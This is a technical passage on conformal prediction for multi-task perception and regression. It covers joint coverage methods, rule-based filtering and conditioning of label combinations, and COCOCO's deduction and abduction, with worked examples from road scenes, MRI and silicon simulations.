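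The excess grows with the number of alternatives. In the digit task that Bortolotti and colleagues use, eight ordered pairs of digits add up to 11, from (2, 9) to (9, 2). The smallest product set that contains them allows the digits 2 to 9 in each position. It has 64 combinations, and 56 of them have the wrong sum.

The same limit applies to numerical outputs. Messoudi and colleagues combine one interval per quantity into a hyper-rectangle, a box with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose the intervals for a car's two map coordinates are each 10 metres long, and the car is in a 3-metre-wide lane that runs along the diagonal of the resulting square. Only about 38 of the square's 100 square metres are in the lane.

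This sometimes makes full consistency incompatible with the coverage target. Suppose fog makes 30 of the 100 scenes indistinguishable, and 15 of them contain a crossing pedestrian while the other 15 contain a turning car. Under the pedestrian/car rules, the only fully consistent outputs without an empty set are {pedestrian} with {crossing} and {car} with {turning}. Either output is wrong on both tasks in 15 of the foggy scenes, so neither task can exceed 85% coverage, regardless of calibration. A list of both pairs would cover all 30 scenes without including a forbidden combination.

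A planner with access to the rules can recover this list by discarding the forbidden half of the product set, because here the rules forbid every combination the system needed to exclude. But suppose the image suggests either a pedestrian crossing or a cyclist turning. ROAD-R also allows a cyclist to cross, so the filtered product set contains all three combinations, and the planner can't determine from it that the image gave no support to a cyclist crossing. Preserving that information requires a list of combinations.

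Whether a list of combinations is practical depends on the number of tasks. With one label per task, ROAD has 10 × 12 × 19 = 2,280 possible combinations, which a computer can check one by one. Each further task multiplies that total by its number of labels. Bortolotti and colleagues say that constructing the product set is their method's main computational bottleneck. For problems with many yes-or-no labels, Cauchois and colleagues use a tree-structured model that represents interactions between labels efficiently.

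## Proofs of coverage for all tasks at once

If three tasks each have 90% coverage, their prediction sets may all contain the true answers in only 70% of scenes. Developers who need 90% joint coverage can set a higher coverage level for each task or calibrate all the tasks together. Both approaches have proofs that hold for finite data, and neither uses rules.

### Splitting α across the tasks

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction. Developers choose a miscoverage level for each task so that the levels add up to the joint α, then calibrate each task separately at its level. The union bound then guarantees joint coverage of at least 1 − α.

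The levels need not be equal, so a driving system with a joint α of 0.1 could allow 2% for the agent and 4% each for location and action.

Splitting a 10% error rate equally across three tasks gives each a level of about 0.033. A finite threshold then requires at least 29 calibration examples, compared with nine for a single task at 90% coverage. Ten tasks need 99. With class-wise calibration, each class must meet these minimums separately. Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels*, state the same limit for the transductive form of the method, where the region contains every possible output if α is below 1/(n + 1).

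Lowering α also makes the sets larger. In the earlier day-and-night example with four classes, the one-minus-softmax threshold was 0.70 at α = 0.1, and the night-time sets held two labels. At α = 0.033, the threshold rises to 0.90, and the night-time sets hold all four.

How much of this growth is unnecessary depends on how often the tasks miss on the same scenes. If each task covers exactly 96.7% and the misses are independent, joint coverage is 90.3%, so a better method could avoid almost none of it. If the misses always occur on the same scenes, joint coverage is 96.7%, and each task could have run at α = 0.1. Heads that share a backbone probably fall between these cases.

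### One score for the worst task

Calibrating the tasks together takes account of their dependence without a model of it. The procedure turns each row of the calibration table into one number:

1. For each calibration example, the developers compute the true label's score on every task and divide it by a scale c_t that they fixed beforehand for that task.
2. They keep only the largest scaled score, S = max(s_1/c_1, …, s_T/c_T).
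3. They take the usual threshold q from the n values of S.
4. For a new input, each task's set contains the labels whose scaled score is at most q.

All the sets contain their true labels exactly when the largest scaled score, S, is at most q. The rank argument therefore applies to S, and joint coverage has the same lower and upper bounds as coverage of a single task. Nine calibration examples are enough for 90% joint coverage, however many tasks there are. The method still outputs one set per task, or one interval per quantity, so the combinations it allows form a product set.

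The scales affect only the size of the sets, but the effect can be large. Suppose the agent head's true labels nearly always score below 0.1, while the action head's often score 0.8. Without scaling, the action score is nearly always the larger of the two and raises q to about 0.8. The agent set then keeps every label with a softmax score of at least 0.2, although a much stricter cut-off would have been enough.

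Sampson and Chan suggested scaling each numerical output by the width of an interval that a trained model predicts for it. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025), in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*, applied this method to reconstructed MRI scans. It covered one measure of image quality almost 100% of the time and another too rarely, although joint coverage was still on target. Wen and colleagues suspect that the predicted widths were unreliable.

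### Ranks instead of raw scores

Ranks have the same scale for every task. Timans and colleagues, who also work on joint class and box sets for object detection, use them in a correction called *max-rank*. The developers replace each score in the calibration table with its rank within its column, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. They then find the highest rank in each row and let r be the k-th smallest of these n ranks, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Each task's threshold is the r-th smallest score in its column.

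With 99 examples, three tasks and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the same examples fit badly on every task, r is 90, and each task keeps its ordinary 90% threshold. If no example fits badly on more than one task, r is 96. The Bonferroni split uses rank 97 in both cases. Counting the rows shows that r never exceeds the Bonferroni rank.

When the ranks come only from the calibration examples, the guarantee is not quite exact, because the new example plays no part in the ranking. Adding it would change any rank by at most one, and at most T examples can share the same highest rank. Without ties, joint coverage is therefore at least

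1 − α − T/(n + 1)

For three tasks, joint coverage could fall short of the target by up to 3 percentage points with 99 calibration examples and 0.3 points with 999. A shortfall can actually occur in small samples. With two tasks, two calibration examples and a target of two thirds, joint coverage is only one third for some score distributions.

### Copulas

The copula method of Messoudi and colleagues starts from the same table. They estimate the copula, then look for a single coverage level u that, when used for every task, gives an estimated joint coverage of 1 − α. They compared three ways of estimating the copula.

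The independence copula assumes no dependence, so u^T must equal 1 − α. For three tasks and α = 0.1, each task may miss 3.5% of the time, which is hardly different from the Bonferroni split. The Gumbel copula describes positive dependence with one parameter, θ, and gives

joint coverage = u^(T^(1/θ))

Setting θ = 1 again gives independence. With θ = 2, each of the three tasks may miss 5.9% of the time, and as θ grows the allowed miss rate approaches 10%. The empirical copula assumes no formula and counts the calibration rows in which every task's score is at or below the level u. If all tasks share one level, this is the same as the max-rank calculation except for the small correction that replaces n with n + 1.

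Messoudi and colleagues tested the three copulas on eight data sets with 2 to 16 numerical outputs. The empirical copula generally came closest to the target coverage, and it gave the smallest median region on seven of the eight. On the eighth, the outputs seemed nearly independent, so there was little dependence to exploit. The independence copula tended to produce regions that were too large.

These results are experimental, since the 2021 method has no finite-sample theorem. Coverage with the empirical copula sometimes fell slightly below its target, for instance on a data set of 1,137 examples with three outputs. Messoudi and colleagues attribute this to the small sample. Only about 100 of the examples were available for calibration in each run, so a shortfall of three to four percentage points would be consistent with the counting argument for ranks.

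According to Wen and colleagues, Park and Cho's later copula method guarantees coverage only in the limit of infinite calibration data, while Sun and Yu's guarantees it for finite data. Sun and Yu let each task have its own level and minimise the sum of the levels. This search takes a lot of computation, and nothing in it requires the tasks to be treated evenly.

### The minimax method

Wen and colleagues restore the exact guarantee by taking the ranks from separate data. They set aside a tuning set, which they use for neither training nor calibration. For each task, F_t(s) is the share of tuning scores that are no higher than s. The calibrated score is then

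S = max(F_1(s_1), …, F_T(s_T))

This is a worst-task score whose scaling comes from data. The functions F_t are fixed before calibration, so the rank argument applies and joint coverage is at least 1 − α for any finite sample. The output is again a product of separate intervals or sets.

The word "minimax" refers to Wen and colleagues' second aim, which is to make the highest single-task coverage as low as possible. Many combinations of thresholds reach the same joint coverage, and some give one task far more coverage than it needs. Raising every task's level to the highest among them cannot lower joint coverage and leaves that highest level unchanged, so they only need to search over one common level. They prove that the method reaches this optimum only as the tuning and calibration sets grow without limit.

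The MRI tests used scans with an eighth of the usual measurements. 656 images were set aside for tuning, and the rest were split 10,000 times into 1,073 calibration and 459 test images. One test predicted four measures of image quality. The other predicted a classifier's scores for five knee conditions on the complete scan. With a 90% target, the independence method reached joint coverage of 92.6% and 93.4%, while the minimax method reached 90.0% in both tests and spread coverage more evenly. On synthetic data, the minimax method performed poorly with too few tuning examples and needed about 5,000 to match the scaled worst-task score.

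Another experiment uses joint coverage for a purpose unrelated to rules. A scanner collects measurements in up to five rounds and stops as soon as the upper limit on the image error is low enough. When Wen and colleagues calibrated each round separately, each had its own coverage guarantee, but coverage at the stopping round fell below the target because the scanner is more likely to stop at a round where the limit is too low. Joint coverage over all five rounds solves this, because the guarantee includes whichever round the scanner stops at. A planner that acts on the smallest of several prediction sets has the same problem, and joint coverage solves it in the same way.

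### Ellipsoids for correlated numbers

All the methods so far return products. For numerical outputs, a different score can produce a region that follows the correlation between errors. If a detector that places a car too far north also tends to place it too far east, the likely positions form a tilted ellipse. The score is the *Mahalanobis distance*:

S = √( (Y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Y − μ) )

Here Y is the vector of true values, μ is the prediction, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the errors, which describes how much each error varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The developers calibrate this single distance in the usual way, and the region contains every output whose distance is at most the threshold. The region is an ellipse for two outputs and an ellipsoid for more.

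Joint coverage is exact if Σ does not depend on the calibration set. Developers can estimate Σ from errors on other data. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (Fisher, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model that predicts a new Σ for each input. A bad estimate of Σ makes the region larger than necessary, but the guarantee still holds.

Suppose the errors in a car's two coordinates are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 metre and a correlation of 0.9. The ellipse with 90% joint coverage has an area of 6.3 square metres, and the Bonferroni square has an area of 15.4. Any rectangle centred on the prediction must have an area of at least 10.8, because each side must cover its own coordinate at least 90% of the time. But the ellipse is the worse choice if a planner needs a separate interval for each coordinate, because it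 spans 4.3 metres along each axis, compared with 3.9 for the square.

Setting data aside for calibration leaves less for training. Razafindrakoto and colleagues avoid this split for kernel regression, which predicts from similarities between examples. They compute a region that contains the one they would get by refitting the model for every candidate output, so it has at least the same coverage. On synthetic data, their regions were smaller than those of split conformal prediction.

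Class labels have no direct counterpart to the ellipsoid because there is no distance or direction from "pedestrian" to "car". A detector could use an ellipsoid for position and speed, but not for agent and action labels.

### A comparison of nine methods

Dheur, Fontana and colleagues (2025) compared a wider range of shapes in *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression*. They ran nine methods on 13 data sets, each with 7,207 to 50,000 rows and 2 to 16 numerical outputs. The results were similar across the three kinds of model they used for the joint distribution of the outputs.

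All nine methods reached the target for the whole output vector, which Dheur and colleagues call marginal coverage and which is joint coverage in the terms used here. The differences lay in how evenly coverage was spread over inputs, the size of the regions and the computing time:

| Region | Methods | Evenness of coverage | Median size | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | M-CP, CopulaCPTS | intermediate | large | shortest |
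| Outputs above one fixed density | DR-CP | poor | small | short |
| Outputs above a density that varies with the input | C-HDR | among the best | smallest of the three most even methods | long |
| Balls around sampled outputs | PCP, HD-PCP, STDQR | poor | largest for PCP | long |
| Balls whose radius varies with the input | C-PCP | among the best | slightly larger than C-HDR | long |
| A ball reshaped by a learned transformation | L-CP | among the best | slightly larger than C-HDR | short |

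"Long" typically means 100 to 200 times as long as the faster methods, because the system has to draw many samples for each input.

The two density methods show a trade-off also found in classification. DR-CP uses one density cut-off for all inputs, much as one minus softmax uses one probability cut-off. DR-CP achieved the smallest average regions but covered hard inputs less well. C-HDR lets the cut-off vary by input, and Dheur and colleagues liken it to APS. Joint coverage, like single-task coverage, therefore does not ensure even coverage across inputs.

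Dheur and colleagues developed C-PCP and L-CP, but favoritism toward their own methods does not fully explain the ranking, since the results matched their theory's predictions and C-HDR came from others. The evidence is indirect for road scenes because the data were tables of numbers, apart from one extension to small images, and no output was a set of class labels.

### Pitfalls from simulations of silicon

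The atomistic study by Fisher and colleagues is also evidence from outside perception, but it used predictions in later calculations, as a planner would. A model predicted the energies of silicon crystals and the forces on their atoms, or the crystals' internal stresses. Fisher and colleagues then used some of these predictions to compute other properties, such as stiffness.

In the direct test, each crystal had between 49 and 385 outputs. Ellipsoids met their joint coverage target with 120 calibration crystals. Calibrating each output separately met the target for individual outputs, but at larger values of α it never covered a whole vector. When the researchers computed stiffness from predicted stresses, the ellipsoids gave consistently smaller regions than the Bonferroni split at similar coverage.

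With 24 energies and 100 calibration crystals, the Bonferroni split had too little data for high coverage targets. Coverage stopped rising once the target reached about 55%, where the formula already sets the threshold at the largest of the 100 scores. Above 76%, the correct threshold is infinite. The flat curve suggests that the program kept using the largest score there, which no longer guarantees the target coverage.

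Less obviously, the calibration groups were not exchangeable with the test groups. Fisher and colleagues calibrated the ellipsoids on random groups of 24 different crystals, because computing 24 distorted versions of each would have taken too much computing time. The test cases were 24 distortions of one crystal, so their errors were more strongly correlated. Synthetic experiments showed that this mismatch pushes the ellipsoids' coverage above the target rate. A perception team would create a similar mismatch if it calibrated on groups of unrelated boxes and then applied the result to 24 consecutive boxes of the same car.

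Later calculations also weakened the guarantee. The ellipsoid's minimum coverage still applies to any exact linear function of the outputs, but the upper limit on coverage may not, so the regions can be too large. Fisher and colleagues' calculation was only approximate, and the reference values came from a different series of approximations. The calibration data did not include the resulting errors, and in some tests coverage fell below the target.

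Calibrating directly for the final quantity can avoid some of the excess size. For the energy needed to remove an atom, Bonferroni intervals were up to 2.3 times as long as those from a score designed for that energy. But the developers must know the later calculation in advance and recalibrate if it changes.

Joint coverage can be too strict a target. A vector of 1,000 outputs counts as a miss whether one value is outside the region or all of them are. Fisher and colleagues therefore also tried conformal risk control, which limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the probability of any miss. It gave smaller regions with high coverage of individual outputs but low coverage of whole vectors.

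### What else is in the set

Joint coverage limits contradictions but does not ensure consistency. The guarantee concerns only whether the product set contains the true combination, and the set may also contain any number of forbidden combinations.

With several tasks, a higher coverage target can add many combinations of classes. Suppose three tasks each have the four classes and night-time scores of the earlier example. At α = 0.1 per task, each night-time set contains two classes, so the sets form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The Bonferroni split for 90% joint coverage puts all four classes in each set, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. These are all the possible combinations, so they always include the true one, along with every forbidden one.

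Developers can avoid the product by scoring whole combinations, for example with one minus the model's probability for each pair of labels. This helps only if the model has learned which pairs belong together. Suppose a foggy scene shows either a pedestrian crossing or a car turning. If each head splits its probability evenly between its two labels and the system multiplies the heads' probabilities, all four pairs get 0.25, so any threshold keeps all of them or none. A model that estimates pairs directly might give 0.49 to each allowed pair and 0.01 to each forbidden one. A threshold between their scores, 0.51 and 0.99, removes the forbidden pairs. But if the model gives the true pair only 0.01 in more than about a tenth of the calibration scenes, the threshold for 90% coverage rises to at least 0.99 and the set includes the forbidden pairs again.

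Ellipsoids have a similar limit. Fisher and colleagues note that rectangular regions may include "unnecessary corners", which an ellipsoid can trim. For a car in a diagonal lane, those corners lie outside the lane. But the ellipse's width depends on the size of past errors, not on where the lane ends, so the ellipse may still include positions off the road.

Wen and colleagues prefer rectangular regions for medical imaging because they are easier to interpret. In a region of any other shape, the interval for one quantity depends on the values of the others. When tasks are linked by rules, the output has to represent that dependence, because whether "crossing" is allowed depends on the agent. A model can learn this dependence from data, but only a method that checks the rules can guarantee that no forbidden combination remains.

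## Proofs that combine coverage with rules linking the tasks

Developers can combine a coverage target with a set of rules in two ways. The system can score whole combinations of labels and return the allowed ones, or it can build a prediction set for each task and then remove labels that appear in no allowed combination across those sets. Both coverage proofs are short. Most of the difficulty comes from wrong or incomplete rules and from the number of combinations to check.

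### Lists of allowed combinations

Neurosymbolic methods combine a neural network with logical rules. In *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) score each whole combination of labels as one minus the model's probability for it. They calibrate this score on the true combinations, so the resulting list of combinations has joint coverage of at least 1 − α. They then delete every combination that breaks the rules, a step they call *semantic filtering*.

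Removing combinations that break the rules cannot remove the true combination if it obeys them. The filtered list therefore contains the true combination exactly when the original list did, so joint coverage does not change. This holds for any score and any number of tasks.

A planner that needs separate sets can derive them from the list. The agent set contains every agent label that appears in at least one listed combination, and the other sets are built the same way. Each set contains its true label whenever the list contains the true combination, so each has at least 1 − α coverage. Every label in these sets is also supported.

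The proof assumes that the true combination always satisfies the rules. If it violates them in a fraction ρ of scenes, the filtered set excludes it in all of those scenes, and the guaranteed coverage falls to 1 − α − ρ. For example, ROAD-R's rule against braking cyclists would exclude the correct combination for every cyclist whom an annotator marks as braking, however high the model's score for it.

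Filtering can also leave nothing. Under the pedestrian/car rules, suppose the agent head gives "pedestrian" 0.9 while the action head gives "turning" 0.9. Multiplying the heads' probabilities gives the middle column:

| Combination | Product of the heads | Conditioned on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian, turning | 0.81 | 0 |
| pedestrian, crossing | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| car, turning | 0.09 | 0.50 |
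| car, crossing | 0.01 | 0 |

If calibration has set the cut-off at a probability of 0.15, the list contains only the forbidden pair "pedestrian, turning", and filtering empties it.

### Building the rules into the score

The right-hand column shows the alternative that Ledaguenel and colleagues call *semantic conditioning*. It sets the probability of every forbidden combination to zero and divides the probability of each allowed combination by their total, here 0.18. The developers then calibrate on these new probabilities. Ledaguenel and colleagues recommend this for networks trained with the same conditioning, because such a network's unconditioned probabilities are often uninformative.

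Conditioning also keeps the coverage guarantee valid when the rules are wrong. The rules are part of a score that the developers fixed before calibration, so the rank argument doesn't require them to be true. A true combination that breaks them gets the worst possible score, 1. If this happens in 4% of scenes and α = 0.1, the threshold rises until the list covers about 94% of the other scenes, which keeps overall coverage at 90%. Filtering after calibration could have let it drop to 86%.

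If the true combination breaks the rules in more than a tenth of scenes, the threshold typically reaches 1, and the list contains every combination, including the forbidden ones. Bad rules therefore make the lists longer but do not reduce coverage. The same is true of filtering if developers give forbidden combinations an infinite score *before* they calibrate.

This protection preserves only average coverage, so as long as the threshold stays below 1, the system misses every braking cyclist and covers other objects more often to compensate. It also works only if the calibration data include the violations. Every annotated box in ROAD satisfies the ROAD-R rules, so calibration on those 22 videos would find no violations, and a rule that fails in another city would still reduce coverage there.

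Conditioning can also hide a conflict between the heads. In the table, both allowed pairs get a probability of 0.50, although the heads had put 82% of their probability on forbidden pairs. A developer can keep a record of the conflict by saving the total probability of the allowed pairs (0.18) before dividing by it.

### The cost of listing combinations

Probabilities add up to one, so at most 1/t combinations can have a probability of t or more. A cut-off of 0.05 therefore limits the list to 20 combinations. But a weak model that often gives the true combination a tiny probability lowers the cut-off, and a cut-off of one in a million allows up to a million combinations.

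Ledaguenel and colleagues note that when the model treats the labels as independent, a program can find the combinations above the cut-off without visiting all the others. Its running time is polynomial in the number of labels and the length of the resulting list. Checking one combination against the rules takes time proportional to the length of the formula that expresses them. Conditioning on the rules is harder because it requires the total probability of all allowed combinations, and no efficient way to compute this is known for rules in general. It becomes practical if the developers can first compile the rules into a circuit of reasonable size, which can compute that total in one pass.

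ROAD's 2,280 combinations don't require any of this, but the number of combinations grows quickly as tasks are added. Even if calibration leaves only three labels per task, ten tasks produce 59,049 combinations and twenty produce about 3.5 billion.

### Pruning separate sets

Pruning does not change joint coverage if the true labels satisfy the rules. When every set contains its true label, those labels form an allowed combination, so pruning keeps them all. If any set lacks its true label, joint coverage has already failed, and pruning cannot restore it because it only removes labels.

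However, pruning can lower a single task's coverage, because it can delete that task's true label when another task's set omits its own. Suppose a pedestrian is crossing, the agent set is {pedestrian, car} and the action set is {turning}. Before pruning, only the action set is wrong. Pruning deletes "pedestrian" because it is incompatible with "turning", which leaves {car} and {turning}, so both sets are now wrong.

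The true label of task t is certain to survive only when every set contains its true label. Writing C′_t for the pruned set, the union bound gives

P(Y_t ∈ C′_t(X)) ≥ P(all sets contain their true labels) ≥ 1 − (α_1 + … + α_T)

No better general guarantee is possible. System B from the earlier example had exactly one wrong label in each of its 20 contradictory scenes, and pruning would empty both sets in those scenes. Coverage of each task would fall from 90% to 80%, while joint coverage would stay at 80%. With three tasks at 90%, the guaranteed minimum coverage of each pruned set is 70%.

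Developers can avoid this loss by calibrating for joint coverage before they prune. If the unpruned sets all contain their true labels at once 90% of the time, each pruned set contains its true label at least 90% of the time. The worst-task score and the Bonferroni split both provide joint coverage, but they make the sets larger before pruning.

With the worst-task score, the product set is the list of label combinations that score below the threshold. Filtering removes the forbidden combinations, and the pruned sets contain each task's labels that appear in the remaining ones. A system that outputs only the pruned sets discards the information about which labels go together.

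A program can prune the sets without listing every allowed combination. It only has to determine, for each label, whether some allowed combination contains it. That can be hard for arbitrary rules, so designers may check the tasks in pairs instead. Suppose the rules put pedestrians on the pavement and cars in a lane, and let only cars turn. The sets are {pedestrian, car}, {pavement, lane} and {turning}. The first round of pairwise checks finds a match for both locations and deletes only "pedestrian", because pedestrians cannot turn. "Pavement" now has no match among the remaining road users, so the program must run a second round to delete it. Repeating the rounds is enough here, but under some rules every label can have a match in each other set without belonging to any complete allowed combination.

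Pruning can also remove useful evidence. Before pruning, {pedestrian} and {turning} contradict each other, which is a sign of a missed label or a wrong rule. Pruning empties both sets, and if the system then fills them with the nearest consistent answer, the planner receives no sign of the contradiction. A monitor can still detect it if the system keeps the unpruned sets. A single deletion is weaker evidence than a contradiction, because sets that contain the truth often also contain unsupported extra labels, but a rise in the rate of deletions may indicate that conditions have changed.

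### Refining the sets in sequence

Doula and colleagues designed *Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets* (KRPS) to predict the agent, location and action of road users. They introduce semantic label consistency among tasks and report proofs that the sets are consistent in this sense and have marginal coverage. According to Manas and colleagues, KRPS represents the relationships between tasks in a knowledge graph, a network of labels and the links between them. It builds the sets in sequence and refines them based on an initial task. Doula and colleagues have released their code.

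The result of a sequential method can depend on which task comes first. Suppose again that a pedestrian is crossing, but now the agent set is {car} and the action set is {crossing, turning}. A method that starts from the agent and deletes incompatible actions removes the true action, "crossing", and leaves {turning}. A method that starts from the action leaves {car} unchanged, because "turning" supports it. The action set still contains "crossing", but nothing in the agent set supports that label. If the method then went back to remove unsupported actions, it would delete "crossing".

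If the second set only loses labels in this way, its guaranteed coverage is 1 − α_1 − α_2. Keeping it at 1 − α_2 takes an extra step, such as calibrating the second task after the refinement. The developers fix the first task's threshold on separate data, give an infinite score to any second-task label that the first set rules out, and then calibrate the second task. The refinement now removes labels from the calibration examples in the same way as from new ones, and the second task's threshold compensates for this. Either guarantee can be called "marginal coverage", so a comparison between methods has to include the coverage level.

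### COCOCO: deduction and abduction

Bortolotti and colleagues designed COCOCO (short for conformality, consistency and conciseness) for models that first recognise intermediate *concepts* and then derive a final answer from them. In the digit task, the concepts are the two digits and the answer is their sum. A comparable driving system might recognise the colour of a traffic light and the positions of pedestrians, then derive whether the car has to stop.

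The method runs on a trained model and does not change it:

1. It calibrates the final answer at miscoverage level α, which gives a set of answers.
2. It calibrates the concepts so that a list of whole concept combinations has joint coverage of at least 1 − β. By default it gives each of k concepts a level of β/k and takes the product set.
3. By *deduction*, it works out which answers follow from the listed combinations.
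4. By *abduction*, it works backwards to every combination that would produce one of the answers in the set.
5. It keeps the answers that are both in the answer set and deduced, and the combinations that are both in the list and abduced.

If the digit sets are {3, 5} and {6, 8} and the answer set is {11, 12}, the four possible digit pairs have the sums 9, 11, 11 and 13. Deduction therefore confirms only the answer 11, and abduction confirms the pairs that add up to it, (3, 8) and (5, 6). COCOCO returns the answer 11 with those two pairs. It returns the concepts as a list of pairs because no product of two digit sets contains exactly those pairs.

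One pass is enough, because a second would delete nothing. If an answer is kept, some combination in the original list implies it, and that combination is also kept because the answer it implies is in the original set. Likewise, if a combination is kept, so is the answer it implies.

Bortolotti and colleagues also prove that the revised pair is the largest consistent pair contained in the original sets, so the revision deletes no more than it must. They call this optimal conciseness, but smaller consistent outputs usually exist, such as a single digit pair with its sum, although these outputs would miss the truth more often.

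Consistency here means that every entry has a compatible partner. If the surviving answers are 9 and 11, the output may also contain the pair (3, 8), which matches 11 but not 9. A user who chooses the answer and the pair independently can therefore end up with a mismatch, so it is safer to choose the pair first and compute its sum.

The coverage proof resembles the one for pruning. With correct rules, the true concepts survive if the concept list contains them and the answer set contains the true answer. The first condition fails with probability at most β and the second with probability at most α, so coverage is at least 1 − α − β. The same floor applies to the answer. Bortolotti and colleagues add a correction for scenes where both checks would have excluded the truth, since the union bound counts these twice:

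P(true concepts survive) ≥ 1 − α − β + P(neither the list nor abduction includes them)

At α = β = 0.1, the guarantee is 80% before the correction. If the two failures always coincided, the correction would raise it to 90%. Developers can estimate the correction on held-out data, but to guarantee 90% they can set both levels to 0.05.

For the default concept list, Bortolotti and colleagues assume that the concepts are independent given the input. Their proof of the list's coverage uses only the union bound, which doesn't require independence.

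Agent and action labels do not determine each other. A car, for example, can do many things. The two-way check still works if we replace "implies" with "is allowed with", and for two tasks it is then the same as pruning.

### Incomplete rules

COCOCO's floor of 1 − α − β assumes that the rules always recover the true answer from the true concepts. When they do not, Bortolotti and colleagues measure the gap with δ, the probability that deduction recovers the true answer, given that the concept list contains the true concepts. The floor for the answer becomes

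(1 − β)δ − α

plus the corresponding correction for double failures. The floor for the concepts has the same form, with α and β exchanged and a separate δ for abduction.

The example is RIVAL-10, an image data set with ten classes and hand-written attributes for each class. Dogs and horses have the same attributes, and so do cars and trucks. If the rules map each shared description to only one class, they can never derive two of the ten classes from their attributes, so δ is 0.8. At α = β = 0.1, the lower bound for the answer drops from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.62.

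The loss arises because the system picks one class when the attributes fit two. If it kept both "dog" and "horse", deduction would never lose the true answer, and δ would be 1 again. Bortolotti and colleagues report that abduction on RIVAL-10 reaches 1. By their definitions, a class follows from its attributes exactly when abduction leads from the class back to those attributes, so given the two different figures, their program seems to break ties in only one direction. Incomplete rules need not reduce coverage if the system keeps every answer they permit, but false rules do reduce it because they exclude the true answer.

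The reduced floor also depends on δ, which nobody knows in advance. For RIVAL-10, the researchers could work it out from the design of the attributes. For rules about traffic, developers would have to estimate it from labelled scenes, and the floor would be only as reliable as that estimate.

### Checking only one side

Bortolotti and colleagues compare COCOCO with simpler strategies that omit part of the two-way check. The last column shows what each would return in the digit example, and the floors assume correct rules:

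| Strategy | Guaranteed coverage, answer / concepts | Output in the digit example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the answer, take the best single guess for the concepts | 1 − α / none | 2 answers, 1 pair |
| Calibrate the answer, add all abduced concepts | 1 − α / 1 − α | 2 answers, 15 pairs |
| Calibrate the concepts, add all deduced answers | 1 − β / 1 − β | 3 answers, 4 pairs |
| Calibrate both, revise only the answer | 1 − α − β / 1 − β | 1 answer, 4 pairs |
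| Calibrate both, revise both (COCOCO) | 1 − α − β / 1 − α − β | 1 answer, 2 pairs |

The second and third strategies are consistent, and they guarantee higher coverage than COCOCO at the same levels because they depend on only one calibrated set. But their prediction sets are larger. Abduction alone, for example, adds all 15 digit pairs that sum to 11 or 12, including pairs that look nothing like the image.

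Ramalingam, Park and Bastani worked on programs that compute an answer from the objects detected in an image. Bortolotti and colleagues match the three strategies from that work to the first, third and fourth rows. The strategy in the fourth row is the closest to COCOCO and returns the same answers, but it leaves the concept list unchanged. In the example, the list still contains (3, 6) and (5, 8), whose sums the system has already ruled out. Half the list is therefore misleading to a user who wants to see which digits produced the sum, though this makes no difference to one who wants only the sum.

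Bortolotti and colleagues place the work of Ledaguenel and colleagues in the first row, with calibration of the final answer only. Developers can use the method that way, but it scores combinations of any labels that the rules mention, which can include the concepts. If they include the concepts, filtering gives one list of consistent combinations with joint coverage of at least 1 − α. However, the list can be large, and calibration requires examples with labels for every concept. COCOCO's default version can calibrate each concept on a different set of examples, so it does not need complete annotations.

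### E-values and size budgets

A doctor or driver may have time to consider only a few options. A variant called COCOCO* lets users limit the size of the prediction set and reports the corresponding coverage level.

It replaces the rank with an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the candidate is the true label. By Markov's inequality, such a number reaches 1/α with probability at most α, so a set that keeps every candidate with an e-value below 1/α has coverage of at least 1 − α. COCOCO* computes the e-value of a candidate with score s from the calibration scores s_1, …, s_n:

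E = (n + 1)s / (s_1 + … + s_n + s)

The ratio is the candidate's score divided by the average of all n + 1 scores. If the scores are exchangeable, each has the same expected ratio. The n + 1 ratios always add up to n + 1, so each expected ratio is 1.

The guarantee is simple but often very cautious. Suppose 99 calibration scores, each equal to minus the logarithm of the true label's probability, average 0.3. At α = 0.1, the e-value method keeps every label with a score below 3.3, or a probability above about 0.04. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, the ordinary conformal threshold is about 0.69, which keeps only labels with a probability of at least 0.5. A score of one minus the softmax probability would be even worse because it cannot exceed 1. If its average is 0.2, no label's e-value can reach 10, so every set contains every label.

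For several concepts, COCOCO* averages their e-values. The average is itself an e-value, whether or not the concepts are independent, so a cut-off of 1/β gives the same guarantee for any number of concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues present this as a way to avoid the Bonferroni correction. However, averaging dilutes a single bad fit. With five concepts and β = 0.1, one badly fitting concept can exclude a combination on its own only if its e-value reaches 50, the same cut-off a Bonferroni split would use. Averaging does better when several concepts fit moderately badly, because their e-values add up.

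The main advantage of e-values is that developers may choose the miscoverage level, a, after they see the scores. Whenever the set misses the true label, that label's e-value is at least 1/a, so a quantity that equals 1/a for a miss and 0 otherwise never exceeds the e-value. The e-value averages at most 1, so this quantity does too. This means the ratio of the actual miss rate to the announced rate averages at most 1.

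This condition on the ratio does not guarantee that the miss rate is at most the average announced rate. Suppose the announced miss rate is 1% in half of all cases and 50% in the other half, and the system never misses in the first half and always misses in the second. The ratios of actual to announced miss rate are 0 and 2, which average 1 as required. Yet the system misses in 50% of cases, while the announced rates average 25.5%. COCOCO*'s joint guarantee assumes that the miss rate is no higher than the average announced rate, which is reasonable if the chosen level varies little.

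With that premise and correct rules, coverage after the revision is at least one minus the sum of the two average levels, again with a correction for double failures. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, limiting the output to two answers and five concept combinations. The average levels were 0.18 and 0.23, so the formula guarantees 59% coverage before the correction. The measured coverage was much higher.

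### Preferences instead of prohibitions

Developers who don't fully trust their rules can use them to raise the score of an unusual combination without excluding it. Ledaguenel and colleagues describe an earlier method by Papadopoulos that adds a penalty to a combination's score for each pair of labels that never occurred together in the training data. The penalty makes new combinations harder to include but still possible, and calibration preserves the coverage guarantee.

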